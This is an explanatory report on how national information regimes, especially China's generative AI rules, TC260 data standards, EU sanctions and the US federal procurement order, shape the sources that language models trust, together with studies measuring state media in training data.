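# How AI Models Trained Under Different National Information Regimes Decide Which Sources to Trust

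## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It can use this ability to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice run on such models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. Developers gather text and train and run models under the information regimes of particular countries, meaning the laws, ownership and habits that determine what people may publish there and which outlets are official. Researchers have begun to measure how much these regimes affect what a model treats as reliable.

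Whether Crimea is part of Russia is a good test question. Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014 and has controlled it since, but most governments regard it as Ukrainian. Li, Haider and colleagues found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) that Russian state outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. Models' answers have also varied. In the tests for *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked in Russian and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini's answers favoured Russia when it relied only on its training and Ukraine when it also had retrieved documents. Chupilkin tested three 2026 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages on ten pairs of statements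 about the war between Russia and Ukraine, two of them on Crimea. The pooled answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by 70 points out of 100 in Ukrainian and only 45 in Russian.

Such a reply could depend on the text the model learned from, later training by its developer, the documents it has just fetched, or a separate program that checks its answers before users see them. A government can influence each of these by different means.

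### Source trust and how to measure it

Source trust is the degree to which a model's answer moves towards what a source says, whether or not anyone names the source. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model believes anything. It also excludes the ratings a model gives when someone asks it to assess an outlet, which can differ from its behaviour. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared ratings with behaviour in 195 cases across 13 models and found that they pointed in opposite directions in 38 cases.

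Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measure the movement directly. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer and record the reply, P₁. They then tell it that a named outlet gives some other number, ask what it thinks now, and record the new reply, P₂. The size of the update is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|.

Suppose a model first answers 40, learns that an outlet puts the figure at 80, and revises to 70. Then Δ, the size of the revision, is 30. In this work, a model has "source discernment" if Δ tends to be larger for more reliable outlets, as measured by the rank correlation between Δ and an outside reliability score. Δ is a slightly loose measure of trust because it also counts revisions away from the outlet's figure. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) adopts this work's useful distinction between misjudging a source's reliability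 and judging it correctly but not using that judgement in the answer.

However, much of a model's trust has no source attached. A model stores what it learns from its training text in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When someone asks about Crimea without supplying any documents, the model answers from its weights, and the reader can't tell from the answer whose articles contributed to it.

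*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed how trust of this kind can arise. The researchers further trained Pythia, a small model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people. Every statement began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements under one string always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and statements under the other always contradicted them. In a second round, the model saw new aliases under both strings, without any accompanying questions and answers. It then did better on questions about the new aliases whose statements carried the previously accurate string. The model had learned more from the string with the better track record, although nobody had told it to. The difference was small,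 and in a harder version of the test the model did even better on aliases introduced under a third string it had never seen before, a result the researchers could not explain. *Taken out of context* (2023) used two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, and the trained model learned to repeat whichever had matched more of the other training examples. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a preference among sources, at least in artificial conditions, but neither traces the origin of a commercial model's preferences.

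Trust in a document that the model has been handed is easier to observe, since the experimenter can change the label and leave the text alone. Schuster and colleagues gave models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They recorded the probability of the answer in table A, first with no sources named and then with a source on each table:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

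If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when table A comes from a government office and table B from a private individual, the source preference (SP) is 0.15. All the offices, newspapers and people were fictional, so the design measures a preference for a kind of source rather than what a model has learned about a particular one, such as the BBC.

An assistant that searches the web must also choose which outlets to show the user. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) isolated that choice by presenting two news stories with the same meaning under different outlet names, asking which had the higher journalistic standards, and counting how often each outlet was chosen. A model can choose an outlet without accepting what it reports. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of source trust, since a model may cite an article to reject it, or adopt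 an outlet's framing without citing anyone.

### Four places where a government can act

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the web. A government can add large amounts of text to that collection or keep text out of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both in China, where the state scripts articles that newspapers then print, and censorship keeps critical articles from appearing. A government can do this without having authority over the developer or even intending to influence AI, so Chinese press controls can affect an American model.

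The balance can also shift without censorship. Li and colleagues attribute a recent fall in the share of independent outlets in English web data largely to publishers blocking the crawlers that collect it. Pages that aren't news matter too. In the op-ed *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, the software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky reports searching the Ukrainian, Russian and English parts of C4, a widely used training collection, for pages that mention Crimea. Dobrovolsky found that 2.6% of them tied it to a Russian address, and that about 95% of those were everyday pages such as hotel listings, bank directories and weather forecasts. The counts depend on a filter Dobrovolsky designed, but they suggest that a state administering a territory can affect training data by changing how ordinary businesses write its address, which a search for propaganda would miss. What a model learns in pretraining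 stays in its weights wherever it is used.

**Post-training.** The developer next trains the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which shapes its manner, its opinions and the subjects it declines to discuss. A government can impose requirements at this stage by law, by contract or by informal pressure. Some officials object when a chatbot declines to answer. In 2024 the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council complained that the chatbots of Yandex and VKontakte would not answer questions about the status of Donetsk and Luhansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

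Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. The common picture of post-training as a removable safety filter over a neutral core is therefore wrong. Anyone who receives a copy of the model also receives the effects of its post-training, although they can train it again. Post-training also affects which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same base from the American company Meta, one with Meta's own post-training and the other trained on output from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and found that their preferences among sources differed markedly.

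**Retrieval** means fetching documents, often by web search, for the model to read before it answers. A government can influence what is fetched by publishing large numbers of free articles in many languages, or by blocking outlets it objects to. Blocking does not always work. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, and nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, including some that the European Union bans. The search system belongs to the service, so a company that installs the model elsewhere can connect it to a different one. The model's readiness to defer to whatever it reads is in its weights, so it remains when the search system changes.

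**Service-level filters.** A service can also run software outside the model that blocks questions or deletes answers, and a government can require it to do so. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that when Ihor Samokhodsky of the Policy Genome project asked Alice in English whether the massacre of civilians at Bucha was staged, Alice gave a factually correct answer, then overwrote it with a statement that it could not respond. One would expect this if the model wrote the answer and another program withdrew it. Later, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) asked Alice in English who started the war. Alice replied with a stock sentence in Russian about preferring to remain silent, but when told to respond in English, it answered "Russia". A filter could produce this, but so could post-training that was more effective in one language than another.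 The distinction matters when a model is exported, because the filter is part of the service and is not exported with the model.

How much of the system stays with the provider depends on how people get the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can change its search, filters or system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) at any time without retraining the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, stress that such copies run without the provider's oversight or content moderation. They tested four of them with an empty system prompt, which in their view bypassed the standard safety training. On Lin's account, an empty prompt could not do this, because it removes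 the standing instructions but leaves post-training unchanged.

### State media and press freedom

State media are outlets that a state owns, funds or runs. The term covers both the BBC, an editorially independent public broadcaster, and Russia's RT, whose editorial line the government controls. State Media Monitor, a database that Li and colleagues use, places each outlet on one of seven levels, from "independent public" to "state controlled", based on its funding, its ownership and governance, and its editorial control. Two levels near the controlled end are for "captured" outlets, public or private. In 2025, the database reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Researchers disagree about such ratings, and even more about ratings of reliability.

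State-coordinated media includes only news text that the state has scripted or selected, wherever it appears. Waight and colleagues needed the term because China's scripted articles run in commercial newspapers as well as party ones, and a list of official websites would miss many of them.

Press-freedom indices rate countries instead of outlets. The best known, the World Press Freedom Index, sorts countries by score into five bands from "good" to "very serious". Waight and colleagues compared these scores with model answers for 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The lower a country's score, the more often a model's answer in that country's language was more favourable to the government than its answer in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Waight and colleagues call their result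 correlational, and a press-freedom index cannot show which articles a model was trained on.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

No single method covers all four places, and most disagreements in this field begin when someone applies a finding about one place to another.

| Evidence | What it can observe | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, contracts, official demands | What a government requires, chiefly in post-training and filters | Whether developers comply, and whether answers change |
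| Counts of outlets in training text | Pretraining text in open collections | The effect on answers; what is in closed collections |
| Training experiments | The effect of chosen text on a model's weights | How commercial developers train |
| Tests with supplied documents | Trust in retrieved text | Which documents a real search would fetch |
| Audits of finished models | The final answer, after every influence on it | Which place produced the answer |
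| One model in several languages | The language gap, a clue to pretraining text | Other causes of the gap, such as uneven post-training |
| Citation counts | Which outlets retrieval brings in and the model shows | Whether the answer follows them |
| Studies of model internals | Preferences stored in the weights | Retrieval, filters, and models with closed weights |

The newest of these approaches is to study a model's internals. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), for instance, searches a model that reads images and text for where it stores the credibility of news brands. The study covers only eight outlets, mostly in English.

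The most informative studies change one influence on a model's answers, such as retrieval or later training, and hold the others fixed. GPT-4o-mini's switch on Crimea is evidence about retrieval because the same model answered with and without documents. Kamińska and Klynina isolated later training by comparing Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with three versions that other groups had adapted, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. The versions disagreed widely on many questions about the war. But when asked about Crimea in Russian, with a prompt that called for careful weighing of the arguments, all four models gave 75% to the internationally recognised position. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that the training text contains so much legal documentation on Crimea that later adaptation could not shift the answer. However, two of the four replies were identical word for word, which would also be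 consistent with adaptation that did not cover Crimea.

Chupilkin's comparison across 112 languages uses the same model throughout and varies only the language. It cannot show why the lean towards Ukraine weakens in Russian. Chupilkin suspects that wartime messaging has entered the training text, and notes that a proper test would require examining that text and changing it to see whether the answers change.

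## What national rules require of AI developers

Laws and standards show what governments tell developers to do, but not how the resulting models behave. Their wording matters because controlling the sources a model learns from is different from controlling the opinions it expresses or the models government agencies may buy. China's rules are the most detailed and include numerical tests.

### China's Interim Measures

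In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Their stated purposes, as translated in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

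Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, along with "fake and harmful information". Because an accurate report can harm the nation's image, accuracy alone does not make a source acceptable.

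Other articles regulate model development more directly. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources and to take effective measures to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. It does not specify whose account counts as true. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop or remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities, so a filter alone is not enough. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, and Article 19 requires them to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the regulator to arrange "technical measures" against it.

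Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. An earlier draft from April 2023 would have required an assessment from every provider of a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese models before release. The Measures are narrower than that, since they exempt models not offered to the mainland public, but a company that wants a mass-market chatbot in China has little choice but to file.

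Providers in China had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which call a model that someone else has already filed, had registered with local offices. They must display that model's name and filing number. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, gives 611 services and 306 applications for November 2025, so the number of services doubled and the number of applications tripled in about a year.

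### The five per cent rule for training data

The Measures do not explain how a provider should test its data or its model, so providers turn to documents from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee published the first, TC260-003, in February 2024, and AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) provides an English text. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which succeeded TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a full translation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard.

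*Cybersecurity technology* (2025), the standard's catalogue entry, classes the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. This label understates the standard's force, because its introduction lists supporting the filing system among its uses. Under TC260-003, providers were likewise to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed. A provider that failed a requirement could explain why and report partial compliance. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

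The rule on sources requires providers to check a source before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of a random sample taken before collection is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. If a sample taken after collection is also above 5%, the provider must not train on any of the data from that source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset.

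"Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 types of risk. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial, including copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The political types are a minority, but the standard does not weight the types, and a single political item is enough to flag a page. A companion standard covers only training data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, introducing a 2024 draft of that standard, explains that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly.

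Suppose a provider draws 400 pages from each of three invented websites:

| Invented source | Pages flagged | Reason | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign news site | 22 | 15 harm the national image, 7 infringe privacy | 5.5% | Excluded |
| Provincial party newspaper | 6 | Copyright | 1.5% | Accepted |
| Free novels site | 30 | Copyright | 7.5% | Excluded |

The rule excludes every page of the foreign news site, including the 94.5% that the checkers did not flag. If they had flagged 20 pages, the share would have been exactly 5% and the site would have passed, because the rule excludes only sources that exceed the threshold. The newspaper passes, but the provider must still filter out its six flagged pages because the standard requires filtering of all training data. The final collection is then sampled again. At least 96% of a manual sample of at least 4,000 items must be free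 of the listed risks, as must at least 98% of an automated sample of at least a tenth of the data.

The rule is less exact than its threshold suggests. The standard sets no sample size for judging a source, and chance affects the result when a source is near the limit. If 4% of a site's pages were objectionable, a random sample of 400 would put the site over the limit about one time in eight. The provider may also choose to check by hand, by keyword or with a classifier, and a keyword search will easily mistake a news report about separatism for a call for separatism.

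The result also depends on what the provider treats as one source. An open dataset of 100,000 pages might include 2,000 from one foreign news site, about 110 of them objectionable (5.5%), and 98,000 from sites where 2% of pages are objectionable. The whole dataset would then contain about 2,070 objectionable pages, or 2.1%, and would pass. After filtering, about 1,890 of the news site's pages would enter the training data, though the provider could not have collected them directly. The standard prevents this only for lists of links, which it treats as the provider's own collection.

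None of this ranks sources by reliability. An outlet that never offends scores perfectly even if its reports are wrong, provided that nobody flags them as "false and harmful". The rule can, however, change the mix of sources by removing critical outlets entirely and leaving official ones in. The standard also requires multiple sources for each language and a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign data, without setting a ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a Taipei newspaper counts as foreign even though it publishes in Chinese.

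TC260-003 came closer to naming outlets by barring as training data any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. That seems to exclude the many foreign news sites blocked by the national firewall, however little illegal or harmful content they contain. The 2025 standard's section on training data has no such clause. An October 2023 draft of TC260-003 would have required providers to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The final version dropped the word "blacklist" but still excluded those sources.

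### Question banks and pass marks

A provider must also test what the model writes. The 2025 standard describes three banks of questions, which the provider should update at least once a month:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by automated check | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
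| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks are the 29 above plus two about inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. CEIAS describes the questions for the last test as part of the bank of 2,000, but in the standard they form a separate bank.

The third bank must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model may refuse only 15 out of 300 questions, so one that refused everything touching on Chinese politics would fail. The first test also penalises answers that harm the national image. Together, the two tests give developers good reason to train models to give steered answers instead of refusing. A steered answer is fluent but follows the official line through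 selection or framing. Models would have to be tested to find out how far developers respond to this incentive.

The standard's criterion for accuracy is that answers should conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two rarely conflict on questions in chemistry, but on a disputed event, a model that followed mainstream perception would follow the most widespread account. In China, the state has considerable influence over which account that is.

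The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and applies the 90% pass mark to that output, so a provider cannot rely solely on a service-level filter to pass. The 2025 version also requires the question banks to cover every language that the service supports, which TC260-003 did not specify. If companies comply, how models answer politically sensitive questions should depend less on the language of the question.

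The standard still calls for filters, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under Core Socialist Values. Services must use keywords, classifiers or other means to screen what users type, and must suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while its successor lets the provider set it.

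Providers can carry out these assessments themselves or hire a third party. CEIAS points out that the questions are not public and that companies most likely write their own, so a model could pass while refusing many harmless questions that resemble sensitive ones. Specialised teams from the regulator, the CAC, have also audited models, with particular attention to their answers on politically sensitive matters, according to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu.

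### Enforcement campaigns

The CAC enforces its rules partly through periodic campaigns, including one against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that in the first phase the authorities removed over 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of how companies responded. Baichuan, a Beijing developer, "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. The security company 360 and another firm improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

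The sentence on Baichuan is the most direct official statement that a campaign changed a developer's choice of sources. It does not include the names of the sources or the reason they were questionable, so they could have been foreign newspapers, pirated books or pages of spam. No outside party checked the claim, and the regulator has an interest in showing that its own campaign got results.

A second campaign began in April 2026. It targeted disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade content nicknamed "digital swill", and also covered model registration and safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). During the first phase, the authorities took down nine open-source datasets for breaking the rules, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Regulators in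 Zhejiang province, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, examined training-text safety and "data poisoning", the planting of harmful or misleading material in training data. DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies while it collects and prepares data.

Science and Technology Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), reprinted from the regulator, reports on the second phase of the campaign. It credits the makers of four leading assistants, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, with strictly vetting their raw training text. Most of the offences it lists are apolitical, such as faked disaster footage, face-swapping and violent cartoons for children. Data poisoning is also a security problem that developers in any country would want to prevent. These reports show that the regulator pays attention to training data, but they contain little about how much of that attention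 is political.

### Approved news sources and official corpora

Neither of the two Chinese standards lists the outlets that a model should believe, which would be an open way to settle source authority. The CAC does keep a list of approved news suppliers for websites, which may republish news only from those suppliers under China's rules on internet news. The October 2021 version named 1,358 suppliers and dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations.

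The Interim Measures connect to those rules only in Article 2, which says that any other state provisions on news and publication also apply. An assistant that retrieves and republishes news articles could therefore fall under the list. The Measures do not extend the list to training data, and a company could comply with them while training on Caixin.

The state also helps produce training text. Article 6 of the Measures promotes public platforms for training data. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works closely with the CAC, released a Chinese-language corpus of about 120 gigabytes for developers to use. Such text can influence a model even without any prohibition, because developers want clean data that carries no legal risk. Other official data projects have little to do with news. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*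 (2026) translates a draft government plan to supply data for industry, including for training robots.

By mid-2024, eleven major state media outlets had set up studios for AI-generated content or joined with others to produce such content and language models, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The report links this to the Party's policy of "public opinion guidance", under which the authorities select and frame what people read as well as removing what they object to. That policy fits fairly well with the standard's requirement for answers on sensitive subjects, although the standard does not mention it.

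### Rules in other countries

Few other governments have written tests of this kind, and several of the rules that most affect which sources a model trusts are not about AI.

| Rule | Names sources? | Names viewpoints? | Whom it binds | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures, 2023 | No | Yes, through Core Socialist Values and prohibited content | Services for the mainland public | National security, public interest, healthy development |
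| European Union: sanctions on RT and Sputnik, 2022 | Yes, individually | No | Operators that carry or help to carry their content | Russian propaganda threatens public order and security |
| United States: order on federal AI purchases, 2025 | No | Yes, as ideologies to keep out | Federal agencies and, by contract, their suppliers | Government should not buy models that put ideology before truth |
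| Russia: instruction to the media, 2022 | Yes, official Russian sources as a class | No | News media | Unverified and false reports about the war |
| India: advisory on AI models, March 2024 | No | No | Online platforms | Bias, unlawful content, election integrity |
| Vietnam: Cybersecurity Law, 2018 | No | Yes, propaganda against the state | Users and online services | National security and social order |

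The European Union's rule is the clearest case of a democracy naming particular outlets. In March 2022 the Council of the EU added Article 2f to its sanctions regulation on Russia. The article forbids operators to broadcast content from listed outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to its broadcast, by any means, including internet services and apps. The first list contained Sputnik and several of RT's language services, and the Council has since added more outlets. The prohibition depends only on the publisher, so it covers accurate reports from RT but not false claims in an unlisted newspaper.

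The article predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI. In 2022 the European Commission took the position that search engines had to remove the listed outlets from their results. The same reasoning could extend to an assistant that retrieves RT stories from the web and quotes them. It is harder to extend to pretraining, where a model may learn from thousands of RT stories and later repeat a claim from them without broadcasting any particular story.

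The American order instead sets requirements for a model's answers and leaves the choice of sources to the developer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

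The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma that distorts answers, and lists concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias among its elements. Critics can reasonably object that a neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas is not neutral. In the order's defence, its principles apply to any partisan judgement, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. A supplier can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. One that breaks the terms risks losing the contract and paying for the model's removal, whereas a Chinese provider that breaks the Interim Measures risks suspension of its service to everyone. Even so, a developer that maintains one model for all its customers may find it simplest to apply the order's terms to all of them.

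China has separate guidance for its own agencies. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, urges lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors but recommends no particular models or suppliers.

Russia's most explicit rule on sources applies to journalists. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor told news media to use only official Russian sources when reporting on it. Within days, parliament made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. Neither measure mentions AI, but together they limit the Russian-language news about the war that developers anywhere can collect. A 2018 Vietnamese law banning online propaganda against the state has a similar indirect effect.

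The United Arab Emirates' media law of 2023 requires media content to respect religious beliefs and the state's symbols and institutions. The law restricts viewpoints but does not list approved outlets. India briefly came close to a licensing system. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry advised platforms to obtain government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users, shortly after a minister objected to an answer by Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Two weeks later, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked platforms to label such models instead of seeking permission.

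## How much state media is in training data, and what it does

Press controls in China or Russia can affect a foreign model through pretraining only if its training data includes text shaped by those controls. Commercial developers keep most of their training data secret, but researchers can search public collections of web text, test whether commercial models reproduce official phrases, and train small models on chosen texts to see how their answers change.

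*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), an early experiment by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that a Chinese company runs under Chinese censorship, with embeddings trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. The Baidu Baike embeddings linked concepts such as democracy and freedom to less favourable adjectives than the Wikipedia embeddings did. The difference carried over to programs that used the embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The encyclopedias also differ in their authors and readers, so censorship may not explain the whole gap. Yang and Roberts later joined Waight and colleagues in looking for the Chinese state's influence in the training data of large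 language models.

### Official wording in Chinese web text

The team searched CulturaX, an open collection drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They compared its Chinese portion, about 189 million documents, with two sets of state-coordinated text. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central authorities. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

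A web page rarely copies an article exactly, since it may add advertisements, menus or other stories. The researchers therefore compared sequences of five consecutive words. If sequence *i* occurs aᵢ times in document A and bᵢ times in document B, the cosine similarity of the two documents is

S = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

S is 0 when the documents share no sequences and 1 when they are identical. A pair counted as a match if S was at least 0.2. For example, if a scripted article contains 400 different sequences and a web page contains 900, each occurring once, and they share 120, then S = 120 / (20 × 30) = 0.2, and the page matches. If the same passage appeared in a page with 3,600 sequences, S would be only 0.1, so the method can miss official passages in long pages.

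To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. The same test with a similar number of Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13% of the collection. Official wording was more concentrated in documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

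A matching page is not necessarily propaganda. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with an official text, and many combined several unrelated items. A critical article that quoted a long official statement could also match. But the two reference sets cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. When Waight and colleagues repeated the search with articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main television news, they found more matches on both sensitive and ordinary subjects.

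### Why a list of official websites misses most of it

A developer who blocked official websites would still collect most of this text, because only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a government domain or from one of the 3,383 Chinese news websites that the researchers could identify. The ten domains with the most matches included Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. These ten supplied about 21,000 matching pages, less than 1% of the total.

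Blocking every site on the researchers' list would therefore leave about 88% of the matches. It would also remove 7.6% of all Chinese documents, and only about one in forty of the removed documents would be a match. The researchers probably missed some official sites, so official sites may account for more than 12.2% of the matches. But even if they accounted for twice that, blocking them all would leave most of the official wording in the data.

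Waight and colleagues see two ways for this wording to reach ordinary sites. Some outlets have to publish government scripts, which Common Crawl then copies. More often, they think, stock official language spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each use. Censorship helps it spread by removing competing descriptions of the same events.

### State outlets in 114 languages

Li and colleagues identified state media by outlet instead of by wording, which let them cover far more countries. They matched the outlets in State Media Monitor to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every page from those addresses that appeared in two open training collections, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About 58 million of these are distinct, because Common Crawl revisits pages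 and many articles appear more than once. The 118 million figure is the relevant one for training, because training on these collections includes the repeats.

The two methods give very different results for Chinese. State outlets account for 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, about an eighth of the share of CulturaX that contains state-coordinated wording. The collections differ, but one would expect a gap if most official wording appears outside official outlets.

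In languages with little text online, state outlets can supply much of what there is:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

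"Controlled" here includes outlets the database calls "captured". The Uyghur figure is the most striking, but it covers outlets from every country that publishes in Uyghur, not just China. Most of the remaining Uyghur state media pages come from unrated outlets. The collection has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so a few active websites can make up a large part of them. A high share of state media need not mean government control of the news. In Norwegian and Hausa, most state media pages come from independent public broadcasters.

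### Why controlled outlets now dominate English state media

Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That sounds as though government outlets had flooded the English web. Yet state media of all kinds were a small part of each crawl, never much above 0.6%, and their share was lower in 2025 than in 2013. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a clearer picture:

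| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets grew slightly as a share of the collection, while independent ones almost disappeared from it.

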